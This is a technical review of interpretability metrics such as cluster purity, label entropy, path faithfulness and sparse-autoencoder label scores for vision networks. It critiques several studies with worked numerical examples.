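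| DETR (transformer detector) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

The standard deviations are between 0.01 and 0.03 and reflect the choice of photographs, since there was only one trained copy of each network. If each of the 19 COCO concepts supplied 50 vectors and these fell at random into 18 equal clusters, the purity would be a little over 0.1. The lowest value in the table is only slightly above that.

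Purity peaks at the last layer in all four classifiers and at the deep layer in both detectors. The fall is steepest in DETR, from 0.48 on COCO at the second of six transformer blocks to 0.22 at the sixth. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that connections from earlier blocks let the later ones specialise in particular detections, and cite an earlier experiment in which DETR gained little from having more than two or three blocks. However, the training data also differed, since the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the picture, and the detectors on COCO itself.

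The effect of architecture is less clear. On both datasets, SWIN's best purity is the highest of the six networks and MobileNetV3's is the lowest. But EfficientNet, a convolutional network with 5.3 million parameters, reaches 0.47 on COCO, against 0.45 for ViT, a transformer with 86.6 million, and is only 0.03 below ViT on VOC. Three networks of each type are too few to establish an advantage for transformers, especially since they also differ in size and task.

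At each network's best layer, purity is 0.08 to 0.20 higher on VOC than on COCO. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to VOC's simpler scenes and annotations. The VOC clusterings also have more clusters, about 25 against about 18 for COCO, which tends to raise purity. The extra clusters would raise it by only about 0.01 by chance, but they can raise it more when the vectors have real structure, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from simpler scenes.

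### Reading impurity as confusion

Mikriukov and colleagues treat an impure cluster as a sign that the network confuses the concepts most common in it. One example is a cluster of bicycles and motorcycles in DETR's second transformer block. Another cluster mixes bears with capybaras, which were not in any of the networks' training data.

Both examples come from a different procedure than the one used for the table. The researchers compressed the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points close together. They then fitted overlapping Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the resulting map and counted each as a cluster. They acknowledge that the compression distorts the data, so two groups that overlap on the map may lie apart in the original space.

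The bicycle example looks weaker on their separation index, which uses the uncompressed vectors. For each concept, the index is the smallest distance between a vector inside the concept and one outside it, divided by the average distance between the concept's own vectors. In the same block of DETR, bicycles score 0.56 and motorcycles 0.44, while cars, trucks and buses score between 0.11 and 0.14. The pairs with low separation in all six networks are cars, trucks and buses with one another, buses with trains, and cats with dogs. Bicycles and motorcycles are not among them. They could still share a cluster, since the index is based on only the nearest pair of vectors, but the index is no reason to single them out.

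### Other causes of impurity

Mikriukov and colleagues traced some impure clusters to labelling errors in which the same object was labelled both "truck" and "car". The object's two outlines are nearly identical, so they produce nearly identical vectors that no clustering algorithm can separate. A single such pair can also push the separation index for cars and trucks close to zero. The "truck" label is also broad, covering vans, pickups and semi-trailers. If a network places vans near cars, its grouping differs from the annotators' categories but is not necessarily wrong.

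The researchers do not count the labelling errors. However, every layer in the table is scored against the same labels, and SWIN reaches a purity of 0.61 on COCO. Labelling errors therefore cannot account for most of the impurity in a layer that scores 0.22, or for the fall from 0.48 to 0.22 between two layers of DETR.

The 3,212 COCO outlines come from 2,382 photographs, so many photographs contribute more than one vector. In a picture of a rider in a field, the vectors for "person" and "horse" both have to suppress the same grass and fence, which may make them similar even if the network represents people and horses quite differently. People and horses do have low separation in EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and DETR, and Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to how often they appear together. Recomputing purity with only the photographs that contain just one of the 19 concepts would test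 this explanation. If the mixed clusters then separated, the shared photographs would be the cause. The researchers report no such comparison.

*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examines how much concept vectors depend on the image background. The team cut objects out of their photographs, pasted them onto other scenes, and measured how well the vectors still recovered the objects' outlines. They tested the same six networks and VGG16, an older convolutional network. Because a local vector is meant only for its own image, they averaged the local vectors of each concept before the test.

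The averaged vector for "cat" did about 7% better indoors than across all backgrounds, whereas most concepts did worse indoors. This suggests that the vector uses indoor scenery as evidence for a cat. Other results are harder to interpret. The vector for "boat" did 18.5% better on scenes with water, which looks like the same effect, but 20.3% better on fields, where boats are rare. Plain backgrounds may make any outline easier to recover, just as rooms full of machinery made almost every concept harder to recover.

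Schwalbe and colleagues also fitted new vectors to images with random backgrounds, and these vectors differed considerably from the originals. This is the more direct evidence that the background affects the vectors. It can lower purity, as when boats and elephants lie close together in three of the networks because both often appear near water. It can also raise purity, since the vectors for aeroplanes may be similar partly because they all have to exclude the sky. Separating these effects from the network's representation of the objects would require fitting each vector on many backgrounds and clustering again, which Mikriukov and colleagues leave to future work.

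The clustering may be poor, because about 18 clusters for 19 COCO concepts leave little room for a concept that takes up several branches of the tree. If near and distant cars end up on separate branches, some other concepts have to share a cluster. Ward's method also favours compact groups, and concepts may not have that shape. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2025) describes concepts in vision transformers as curved surfaces and reports better results than with linear descriptions.

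Mikriukov and colleagues also ran a retrieval test, which doesn't depend on clustering. For every vector, they looked up the nearest other vectors and scored how many belonged to the same concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five neighbours, DETR's second block scores 0.73 and SWIN's last layer 0.70, although SWIN has much higher purity. The clustering thus seems to understate how well DETR groups its concepts. But clustering does not explain the low purity in DETR's last block, where the retrieval score also drops, to 0.39.

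The fitting could have caused that drop, because different weights can reproduce the same outline. In the wheel example, (2, −2) works as well as (1, −1), yet the two vectors are 1.41 apart, and Ward's method relies on such distances. If the fits in DETR's last block were arbitrary, even slight changes to the image should alter them easily. The researchers added strong random noise to the photographs and correlated the new vectors with the old ones. The average correlation was 0.79 in the last block and 0.62 in the second, so the vectors were more stable in the less pure layer.

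The last block also retains information about the concepts. When the researchers fitted one Net2Vec vector per concept to all the images, the resulting outlines overlapped the annotators' more closely in this block than in any other layer they compared, scoring 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. Averaging the local vectors gave only 0.31. Each concept evidently has a direction that picks it out across photographs, but the local vectors emphasise features that vary from one photograph to the next. A layer can therefore have low purity and still contain usable information about each concept, although this does not prove that the block can distinguish a bus from a truck, because the outlines only separate an object from its surroundings.

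### What follows from an impure cluster

An impure cluster shows that, in one layer, similar weights separate different concepts from their surroundings. Before concluding that the network confuses the concepts, one would have to rule out double labels, shared photographs and similar backgrounds, and find the same mixture with another clustering method. Cars, trucks and buses come closest to this standard, because their separation is low in all six networks, but the researchers also found the labelling errors in these categories.

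Even a mixture that passed all these checks would be evidence about only one layer. Later layers can amplify a small difference between two concepts or use information that the local vectors leave out. Purity is also unlikely to measure how well a network as a whole distinguishes concepts, because it falls towards DETR's output, and a working detector is unlikely to get worse at distinguishing concepts as it nears its answer. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that overlapping concepts might lead to detection errors, but they did not check whether the objects in mixed clusters were the ones the networks got wrong.

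If someone names each cluster after its most common concept, a purity of 0.48 means that the name is wrong for 52% of the vectors, whether the cause is the annotation, the scenery, the clustering or the network. A mixed cluster with a single name is therefore a poor unit of explanation, but it can be a good place to start looking for mislabelled images or categories that are too broad.

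## Purity against class labels: cluster paths and a colour shortcut

Outlining objects pixel by pixel takes a lot of work, but every classification dataset already comes with class labels. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) uses these labels to score an explanation method that groups whole images. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also applied the method to a network they had trained to rely on a misleading cue. They knew what this network had learned, so the experiment shows what a high purity can mean.

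### From clusters to paths

The method extends an earlier one by İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) in *PathFinder*. They ran images through a trained network, recorded the activations at several layers, and clustered each layer separately with k-means. K-means places K centres among the data points, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Each image belongs to one cluster per layer, and the sequence of cluster numbers is its path. An image in cluster 2 at one layer, cluster 5 at the next and cluster 1 at the last has the path 2→5→1.

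İrsoy and Alpaydın tried this on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, with 30 clusters in one layer and 15 in the next. Four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros, and the average image of each path showed a different style of handwriting. Rare paths revealed unusual cases, such as a few images that the network classified as zeros although they fell into a cluster of sixes. İrsoy and Alpaydın judged the paths by eye, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler added numerical measures.

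A path is scored as a cluster of all the images that share it. Grouping images by path splits each layer's clusters further, so the weighted purity of the paths is at least as high as that of the purest single layer, and adding a layer never lowers the paths' purity.

### Four measures

Path complexity is the number of possible paths, found by multiplying together the number of clusters in each layer. Four layers with five clusters each allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 paths. Kroeger and Bindschaedler prefer low complexity because people find a small set of paths easier to follow.

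Weighted-path purity is the size-weighted purity defined earlier, with paths as the clusters and the dataset's classes as the labels. It is the only one of the four measures that uses the true classes.

Decision-alignment faithfulness measures how well the path alone predicts the network's output. Each path becomes a row of zeros and ones with one position per cluster. With three clusters per layer, the path 0→2→1 becomes 100 001 010. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, then learns to predict the network's output from these rows. The forest serves as a proxy for the network. If f(x) is the network's output for image x and g is the forest's prediction from the path of x, then

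faithfulness = share of images for which g(path of x) = f(x).

Kroeger and Bindschaedler use forests of 100 trees and split the images 80/20 for training and testing. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives the same formula for proxies in general, under the name "surrogate fidelity". *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) points out that the measure compares a proxy with the original model's output, so repeating the model's mistakes raises its score.

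Path agreement measures how stable an image's cluster path is under added noise or rotation. It is the share of layers in which the altered image stays in the same cluster as the original. For example, if the path changes from 0→1→1→1 to 0→1→1→2, the agreement is 0.75. The score for a dataset is the average over its images.

### Cats, dogs and coloured squares

For their main test of the method, Kroeger and Bindschaedler took the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and pasted an 8-by-8-pixel coloured square at a random position in each image. With a probability of 90%, a cat got a red square and a dog a blue one. The other images apparently got squares of random colours. They trained a small convolutional network on these images for 100 passes. They also made a corrupted version of the dataset, in which the colour was unrelated to the animal.

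The network classified 96.5% of the normal test images correctly, but only 54% of the corrupted ones. A rule that used only the colour would correctly classify the 90% of normal images with a matching square and half of the others, or 95% in total. It would correctly classify half of the corrupted images. The network did slightly better than this rule on both sets, so it may have learned a little about the animals, although Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that it learned only the colours.

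They clustered the activations of the last convolutional layer and the three fully connected layers into 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters respectively. They used a third cluster for the last layer because trials with different numbers of clusters kept producing a group of images that fitted neither colour rule. There are 24 possible paths, but three of them contain 9,997 images. The counts below come from the paper, and the purity and entropy are calculated from them.

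| Path | Cats | Dogs | Colours of the squares | Purity | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue path, 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red | 0.989 | 0.09 |
| Red path, 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, 4 other colours | 0.991 | 0.07 |
| Mixed path, 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | about 80 to 90 of each of many colours | 0.509 | 1.00 |

The weighted purity is (4,526 + 4,531 + 431) / 9,997 = 0.949, and the weighted entropy is 0.16 bits. Since cats and dogs are equally common, the homogeneity is 0.84. The mixed path holds 8% of the images but contributes 53% of the entropy.

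Kroeger and Bindschaedler report a weighted purity of 0.96 for the normal test set and 0.54 for the corrupted one. The 0.96 probably differs from 0.949 because the two figures describe different images. The counts in the table appear to cover 9,997 of the 10,000 training images used for clustering, whereas 0.96 refers to test images. The three missing training images cannot explain the gap, because the purity would still be 0.949 if each had its own path.

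### High purity from the wrong pattern

Clusters based on colour alone would have a class purity of about 0.95 on the normal data, for the same reason that a colour rule would be 95% accurate. A network that recognised cats and dogs by their ears and muzzles could produce paths with the same purity. Readers therefore cannot tell from class purity which pattern the images in a path share.

Nearly all the images that lower the purity of the red and blue paths show an animal with the other animal's colour. According to the table, the red path contains 41 dogs but at most five images without a red square, so at least 36 of those dogs had red squares. In the blue path, at least 50 of the 52 cats had blue squares.

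Scoring the same paths against the colours gives a purity of 0.999 for the red path and almost exactly 1 for the blue path. If the mixed path contains no red or blue squares, the weighted purity against the labels "red", "blue" and "other" is also above 0.99. This is higher than the 0.949 for the classes, but it requires colour labels, which the researchers had only because they pasted in the squares themselves. Ordinary datasets don't have labels for a misleading cue that nobody has suspected yet.

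Such cues occur in ordinary datasets. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) calls a visual feature "core" if it is always part of what defines the object, and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) identifies human hands as a spurious feature for the class "king snake". For a range of classes, it also presents images that contain a spurious feature but not the object, and that four ImageNet classifiers still assigned to the class. Photographs of king snakes in people's hands could form a cluster with a class purity of 1 whether the classifier relied on the snakes or on the hands.

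### Why purity fell with accuracy

The accuracy was 96.5% and the purity 0.96 on the normal test data, compared with 54% and 0.54 on the corrupted data. The two measures match closely because grouping the images by path is almost the same as grouping them by the network's output. The three paths in the table end in three different clusters of the last layer, so the last number alone identifies the path. That layer consists of the network's scores for "cat" and "dog".

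Suppose the clusters matched the network's predictions perfectly, with one cluster for all the images it classifies as cats and another for all those it classifies as dogs. If most predictions in each cluster are correct, the most common true label in each cluster is the predicted one, so purity against the true labels equals the network's accuracy. If a network makes many errors, clusters that match its predictions must therefore be impure in the true labels.

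If 500 images have red squares and 500 have blue ones, and each group is half cats and half dogs, a network that labels every image with a red square a cat and every image with a blue square a dog is right half the time. Clusters that follow the colours have a purity of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit against the true labels, but a purity of 1 and an entropy of 0 against the predicted labels. In the actual corrupted data, many squares have other colours, for which the network's outputs may be mixed, so the purity against the predicted labels is probably somewhat lower than 1.

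Kroeger and Bindschaedler interpret the purity of 0.54 as a sign of random or nearly random grouping, but their own checks suggest that the network still grouped the corrupted test images by colour. For each of these images, they found the 75 training images with the most similar activations at each layer. Images with red squares still had more than 90% red neighbours. Heatmaps from four gradient-based methods also placed nearly all the evidence inside the red and blue squares. Low class purity is the correct result for this network because colour no longer had anything to do with the class. A method that reported pure clusters of cats and dogs would have misrepresented how the network worked.

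The difference between the two kinds of purity has a limit. Replacing true labels with predicted ones changes only the labels of misclassified images, and each such change moves the size of a cluster's majority by at most one. For any clustering, therefore,

|purity against true labels − purity against predicted labels| ≤ 1 − accuracy.

The two can differ by at most 0.035 when the network's accuracy is 96.5%, but by as much as 0.46 when it is 54%. The choice of labels therefore hardly matters for an accurate network, but it can matter a lot for one that makes many mistakes, which is also the kind people most need explained.

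Purity against true labels depends on both the clustering and the network's accuracy, so comparing it across networks may mostly show which network is more accurate. Purity against predicted labels depends only on whether images in the same cluster get the same output, and it avoids some labelling errors. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) describes 50 ImageNet pictures labelled "tiger cat" whose activations formed two clusters, one of which consisted of tigers. If a clustering groups those tigers with correctly labelled ones, the mislabelling lowers its purity against true labels, but not its purity against predicted labels if the network classifies them all as tigers.

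Purity measured against predicted labels still cannot show whether the network relies on the wrong pattern. Red and blue clusters would be pure in the predicted labels, but so would clusters based on the animals' shapes if the network relied on shape. The score also tends to rise for layers closer to the output, because their activations increasingly resemble the prediction.

### What the paths predict about hair colour

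Purity against predicted labels is closely related to decision-alignment faithfulness. Naming each path after its most common predicted label gives a very simple proxy for the network, and purity against predicted labels is exactly the share of images on which the two agree. The random forest can also combine information from paths that share some clusters. Testing it on unseen images removes the automatic advantage of tiny clusters, since a path that occurred only once in training may not help with a new image.

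Kroeger and Bindschaedler measured faithfulness on a convolutional network that sorts celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset into bald, black, blond, brown and gray hair. Its accuracy was 90.08% on the training images and 87.15% on the test images. They took 10,000 training images and formed five clusters in each of three intermediate layers, then varied the number of clusters in the last layer:

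| Clusters available to the forest | Possible paths | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate layers only | 125 | 78% |
| Last layer only, 5 clusters | 5 | 71% |
| Intermediate layers and 5 in the last | 625 | 81% |
| Intermediate layers and 10 in the last | 1,250 | 88% |
| Intermediate layers and 15 in the last | 1,875 | about 90% |

Using more than 15 clusters in the last layer brought little improvement. Kroeger and Bindschaedler choose the number of clusters at which faithfulness levels off, so the reported value is close to the best their method can reach.

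The last layer contains the five output scores, and the highest score determines the prediction. The figure for this layer is still only 71% because k-means divides the images by the distances between their scores, and its boundaries need not lie where the highest score changes from one class to another. The intermediate layers supply some of the information lost in the coarse clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see the rise from 71% to 81% as evidence that these layers provide context about the network's decisions. If the forest had the exact output scores, though, the intermediate layers could add nothing, so the rise does not measure how much those layers contribute to a decision.

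An agreement of 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because a proxy could reach it without using any information about the network. The network classifies about 90% of the training images correctly, so a proxy that always gave the correct label from the dataset would agree with it on those images and miss all of its mistakes. The forest's overall score does not show how many of these mistakes the forest reproduces. Measuring that would require computing the agreement separately for the misclassified images.

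The 90% establishes that the paths retain most of the information needed to predict the output, including for images the forest has not seen, but not that the network reaches its output the same way as the forest. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) stresses that a proxy remains a separate model, and mentions attempts to measure "internal fidelity" by checking whether the proxy and the original attach similar importance to the same features. A cluster of portraits may help the forest because its members all wear suits, even if the network ignores clothing and suits just happen to be common among gray-haired men in the dataset. Testing whether the network uses a pattern requires changing the pattern and observing the output.

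Even a small mismatch between proxy and network can matter. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear proxies to networks that predict quantities instead of classes. Several proxies matched the networks' outputs closely but predicted the real data worse than the networks did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A proxy can thus closely match a network but miss the behaviour that makes the network better than a simple model.

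### Looking along the paths

The 10,000 portraits followed 131 different paths, and the 40 most common paths accounted for about 93% of the portraits. Kroeger and Bindschaedler looked at the images in six paths. One path for gray hair contained mostly men in formal suits, while another contained men and women in pictures tinted yellow or pink. One path for blond hair had warm, earth-toned backgrounds and included several brown-haired people whom the network classified as blond. Another had plain black or white backgrounds and no errors among the displayed images.

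A small path of eight images with very light brown hair shows the difference between the two kinds of label in real data. The network classified all eight people as blond, and four of these predictions were wrong according to the dataset. The purity is therefore 1 against predicted labels and 0.5 against true labels. Kroeger and Bindschaedler suspect annotation errors or genuinely ambiguous hair, so the low class purity may be weak evidence about the network.

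The researchers conclude that clothing and hair shade very likely guided the decision for the men in suits. The images alone don't support so strong a conclusion. The evidence from the coloured squares was stronger because the researchers changed the colours and the accuracy collapsed. They could have edited the clothing in a similar way. The evidence about backgrounds is somewhat better. They also ran CRAFT, Fel and colleagues' method for estimating each concept's effect on the output, and its six most important concepts for "blond" included warm orange hues and dark backgrounds.

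Paths were also less stable than predictions. With moderate noise, 90% of the cluster assignments stayed the same, compared with 93% of the predictions. When the researchers shifted the portraits by up to 5% and rescaled them by up to 10%, path agreement fell to 78%, while 92% of the predictions were unchanged. They recommend path agreement as an early warning that a network is becoming unreliable. Some of the difference, however, comes from the method itself, because an image close to the boundary between two clusters can switch clusters after a tiny change in its activations, even if the change does not affect the output.

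### Paths through an ImageNet transformer

To test whether the method works at a larger scale, Kroeger and Bindschaedler applied it to a vision transformer trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Using 150,000 images, they clustered each of three intermediate layers into 20 groups and the output scores into 100. This gives 800,000 possible paths, of which 28,712 (3.6%) occurred. They take this low share as a sign that the network concentrates on a small number of paths. There is real concentration, since random assignment with equal chances would have produced about 137,000 different paths. But it is weaker than the 3.6% suggests, because 150,000 images could have followed at most 19% of the possible paths.

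They report no purity for these paths. A raw value would be hard to interpret, so a shuffled-label baseline would be essential. The 1,000 most common paths cover 47% of the images, and the others average about three images each. Every path has at least one image with its most common label, so with 28,712 paths and 150,000 images, the weighted purity is at least 0.19 even if the labels are random. A single cluster containing all the images would have a purity of 0.001.

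To name the clusters, Kroeger and Bindschaedler showed GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, groups of images whose paths differed in only one layer, and asked it for the visual motif that set each group apart. The names included "cool blue hues" for the first layer, "cloudy backgrounds" for the next and "arched scorpion silhouettes" for the output. The progression from colours to objects is plausible, and the researchers find that the names fit the images. However, the instructions required a name for every group, so a group whose images had nothing in common would have received one too. Class purity could not have identified such groups, because a cluster of bluish pictures from many classes also has low purity against 1,000 class labels, however well its name fits.

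## Label entropy and label purity of single sparse-autoencoder features

K-means puts each image in exactly one cluster per layer, although a photograph of a blue bus on a wet road could belong to several. A sparse autoencoder avoids this restriction. It is a second network that converts the first network's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given image. Each position in the list is called a latent, and ideally each latent responds to a single concept, such as "blue" or "bus". To score a latent, researchers treat the images that activate it most as a cluster and calculate how mixed their labels are. The main results below come from transformers, so they are only indirect evidence about convolutional networks.

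### From a latent to a group of images

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained an autoencoder called PatchSAE on the image encoder of CLIP. CLIP is a pair of transformers from OpenAI, one for images and one for text, that learned to give a picture and its caption similar representations. The image encoder divides a picture into 14 by 14 patches and represents each patch by 768 numbers. PatchSAE takes these numbers from the eleventh of twelve layers, multiplies them by a matrix of weights and sets negative results to zero, which gives 49,152 latent activations per patch. Another matrix turns the latents back into 768 numbers. Training minimises

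reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the latent activations).

The penalty, whose strength is λ, reduces the number of latents active at once. On average, about 149 of the 49,152 are active.

For each latent, Lim and colleagues call the images with the highest activations its reference images. They describe two ways to combine an image's patches into one value, either averaging the activations or counting the patches with activations above 0.2. The choice can change which images are selected. For example, an image with ten patches at 5 and the rest at zero has a higher average than one with 100 patches at 0.3, but a lower count. Both methods give higher values to images where the pattern fills much of the picture, so the reference images for a small object may show it unusually large.

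The groups overlap because one image can be a reference image for many latents. Some images may belong to no group, so coverage matters here too.

### Label entropy weighted by activation

Let S(c) be the sum of a latent's activations over the reference images with class label c. Lim and colleagues define the share of each label as

p(c) = S(c) / Σ S(c),

where the sum runs over the labels. They then use these shares in the entropy formula for clusters, so images count in proportion to their activations. They take this label entropy from Fry (2024), who had earlier trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image encoder.

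Suppose a latent has four reference images: two of tabby cats, with activations of 9 and 7, and one each of a sofa and a lamp, both with activations of 2. The cat images account for 16 of the total activation of 20, so the label shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. Without the weights it would be 1.5 bits. Weighting can also raise the entropy, as with three hen images at 1 and a fence image at 3, where it goes from 0.81 bits to 1. If the reference images all have similar activations, the weights make little difference.

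A high label entropy can come from noise or from a concept that cuts across classes, and how often and how strongly a latent is active helps to tell these apart. Lim and colleagues plotted the latents by these two statistics. Many of the rarely and weakly active latents had high entropy and made no sense to the researchers. They found more interpretable latents among those that were often and strongly active, where low entropy tended to indicate a specific class and high entropy a shared style. One latent responded to the word "MILK" in a picture. However, the researchers based this on examples they inspected themselves, and they say that the statistics do not guarantee that a latent is interpretable.

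They also tested whether the latents affect CLIP's classifications. Replacing the layer's activations with PatchSAE's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%. Switching off the latents most often active for each class reduced it much further, while switching off the same number of random latents had little effect until many were switched off. This shows that some latents carry information CLIP uses to classify images, but the test doesn't validate label entropy, because the researchers chose the latents by how often they were active for a class, not by their entropy.

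### Label standard deviation

Like purity, entropy does not measure how similar the labels are. A latent that responds to ten breeds of dog has the same entropy as one that responds to ten unrelated blue things, if the activations are equal. Lim and colleagues therefore also measure the standard deviation of the labels. This relies on ImageNet taking its classes from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words. They expect a dog latent to have high entropy but a low standard deviation, and a blue latent to have high values of both.

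The paper gives no formula for the standard deviation of a latent's labels. If the calculation uses ImageNet's class numbers, it works well for dogs, which occupy 118 consecutive numbers. Labels spread evenly over that range have a standard deviation of about 34, compared with 289 for labels spread evenly over all 1,000 classes. The calculation works badly for vehicles, because the usual numbering lists most man-made objects alphabetically. Ambulance is 407, minivan is 656 and sports car is 817, so a latent that responded equally to these three would have a standard deviation of about 170. That is five times the figure for dogs, although the concept is hardly broader. The distance between labels in the WordNet tree would be a better basis.

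### Label purity in SPARC

A simpler score is the number of a latent's top images that share a label. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) used it in *SPARC* to evaluate an autoencoder trained jointly on the activations of CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and DINO, a vision transformer that learns without captions or class labels. For each image and its caption, SPARC adds up the three networks' scores for every latent, keeps the latents with the highest totals and sets the rest to zero in all three networks. It also learns to reconstruct each network's activations from the other networks' latents.

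Label purity for a latent is

purity at N = max over c of (number of the top N images that contain label c) / N.

The photographs come from Open Images, where one picture can have several labels. The shares of different labels can therefore add up to more than 1, and two labels can both have a purity of 1. If a latent responds to road surfaces and its top ten images all show streets with cars, the purity is 1 because of "car", even if no label for road exists.

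Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared SPARC with Universal Sparse Autoencoders (USAE), an earlier method that picks one network at random at each training step and reconstructs all the networks from its latents. The averages cover only latents that are active at least sometimes:

| Images per latent | CLIP image: SPARC | CLIP image: USAE | CLIP text: SPARC | CLIP text: USAE | DINO: SPARC | DINO: USAE |
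|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Top 25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Top 50 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Top 100 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

SPARC leads in every row. The standard errors are at most 0.004, but they measure variation across latents, not across repeated training runs. The comparison also leaves out inactive latents, which make up 15.6% of SPARC's latents and, for USAE, 31.0% in the CLIP image encoder and 9.3% in DINO. Counting them as zero would widen SPARC's lead at ten images from 0.19 to 0.26 for the CLIP image encoder and narrow it from 0.15 to 0.09 for DINO.

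Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues caution that the Open Images labels are incomplete and may not correspond to what the latents detect, so they don't treat purity as proof of whether a latent represents a single concept. They use the scores mainly to compare SPARC and USAE under the same labels. Even this comparison could be unfair if one method finds more colours and textures, for which the dataset has few labels. A separate test also favoured SPARC. For each of 432 labels, they picked the single latent that best predicted whether an image had the label, and SPARC's prediction errors were lower than USAE's in all three networks. This test also depends on the dataset's labels, so it could have the same bias.

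The researchers also used the labels of the top 50 images to check whether a latent has the same meaning in different networks. They counted how often each label occurred in each network's top images, then divided the overlap of the counts by their combined size. SPARC scored 0.80 and USAE 0.22, where 1 means identical counts. Part of SPARC's advantage is built in, since it forces the same latents to be active in all the networks. With this constraint but without the training on reconstructing one network from another, it scored 0.73.

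### What the top images leave out

Ten images have at most ten different class labels, so their label entropy cannot exceed log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, with or without weights. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the maximum would be 9.97 bits. The cap hides differences between broad concepts. A latent that responds equally to 20 classes has a true entropy of 4.32 bits, and one that responds equally to 200 classes has 7.64. If their top ten images are random draws from those classes, the expected unweighted entropies are about 2.9 and 3.3. A difference of more than three bits shrinks to about 0.4, so label entropies are comparable only when they are computed from the same number of images.

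Small groups of images also give little information about weaker activations. Suppose a latent responds to ten school buses with an activation of 10 each and to 1,000 other yellow things with an activation of 0.5 each. The top ten images have a purity of 1, and someone looking at them would probably name the latent "school bus". But school buses account for only 100 of the 600 units of activation, or 17%, so "yellow" would be a better name.

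SPARC's scores suggest that this problem is common. For CLIP's image encoder, average purity falls from 0.80 for the top ten images to 0.64 for the top 100 and 0.53 for all, which presumably means all the images that activate the latent. Some decline is expected because luck raises the purity of small groups. In the earlier coin-flip example, purity fell from 0.62 to 0.54 when the group grew from ten to 100. SPARC's purity falls twice as much between the same sizes, probably mostly because the images that activate a latent more weakly are more varied. Sampling images from several ranges of activation, not just the top, would show at what level the images start to depart from the latent's concept.

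### Stripes scored by class and by attribute

A latent that responds to stripes can be impure by class and pure by attribute, like the earlier cluster of sky patches. Suppose its top ten images show two zebras, two tigers, a deckchair, a flag, a towel, a shirt, a tent and a bee. If the latent activates equally on all ten, the class purity is 0.2 and the label entropy is 2.92 bits, close to the maximum. If an annotator instead labels each image as striped or not, the purity is 1 and the entropy is 0.

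Choosing the labels to suit the latent can make a meaningless latent look pure by chance. Suppose a dataset has 312 independent attributes, each present in half of the images. The chance that ten random images all have a given attribute is only 1 in 1,024, but the chance that they share at least one of the 312 is about 26%. Researchers who search a long list for the best match therefore need to compare the result with what meaningless latents achieve. Purity also doesn't measure how many striped images the latent misses.

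### Matching latents to annotated attributes

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, address several of these problems. They use all the images on which a latent is active and compare them with all the images that have a given attribute. Precision is the share of the latent's images that have the attribute, which is its purity against that attribute. Recall is the share of the attribute's images on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them:

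F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A single latent may capture only part of a concept. If 100 photographs show striped birds and a latent is active on 50 of them and on no other photographs, its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. If a second latent is active on 40 of the remaining striped-bird photographs and on ten photographs of other birds, the two latents together cover 90 of the 100 striped-bird photographs with ten false positives, and F1 rises to 0.90.

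Klotz and colleagues propose a procedure that looks for such combinations. It picks the latent that best matches the attribute, removes the images this latent covers, and looks for the latent that best matches the rest. It stops when F1 no longer improves or, in their main experiments, after three latents. They recommend giving precision more weight than recall when choosing each latent, since another latent can cover the images that one misses. They subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size to correct for the advantage of having more latents to choose from.

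A latent can match an attribute without detecting it, for example if striped birds in the dataset usually sit among reeds. Klotz and colleagues therefore created pairs of images that differ in one respect. They used an image generator, Flux2, to change a single attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. They then checked whether the latents for the added attribute switched on and those for the removed attribute switched off. Each change counts as 1, 0 or −1, and

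TAPAScore = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute.

If the latents for the added attribute switch on in 60% of the pairs, those for the removed attribute switch off in 50%, and no latent changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the researchers only removed objects. The score measures what makes a latent respond, but not whether the network uses that latent for its output.

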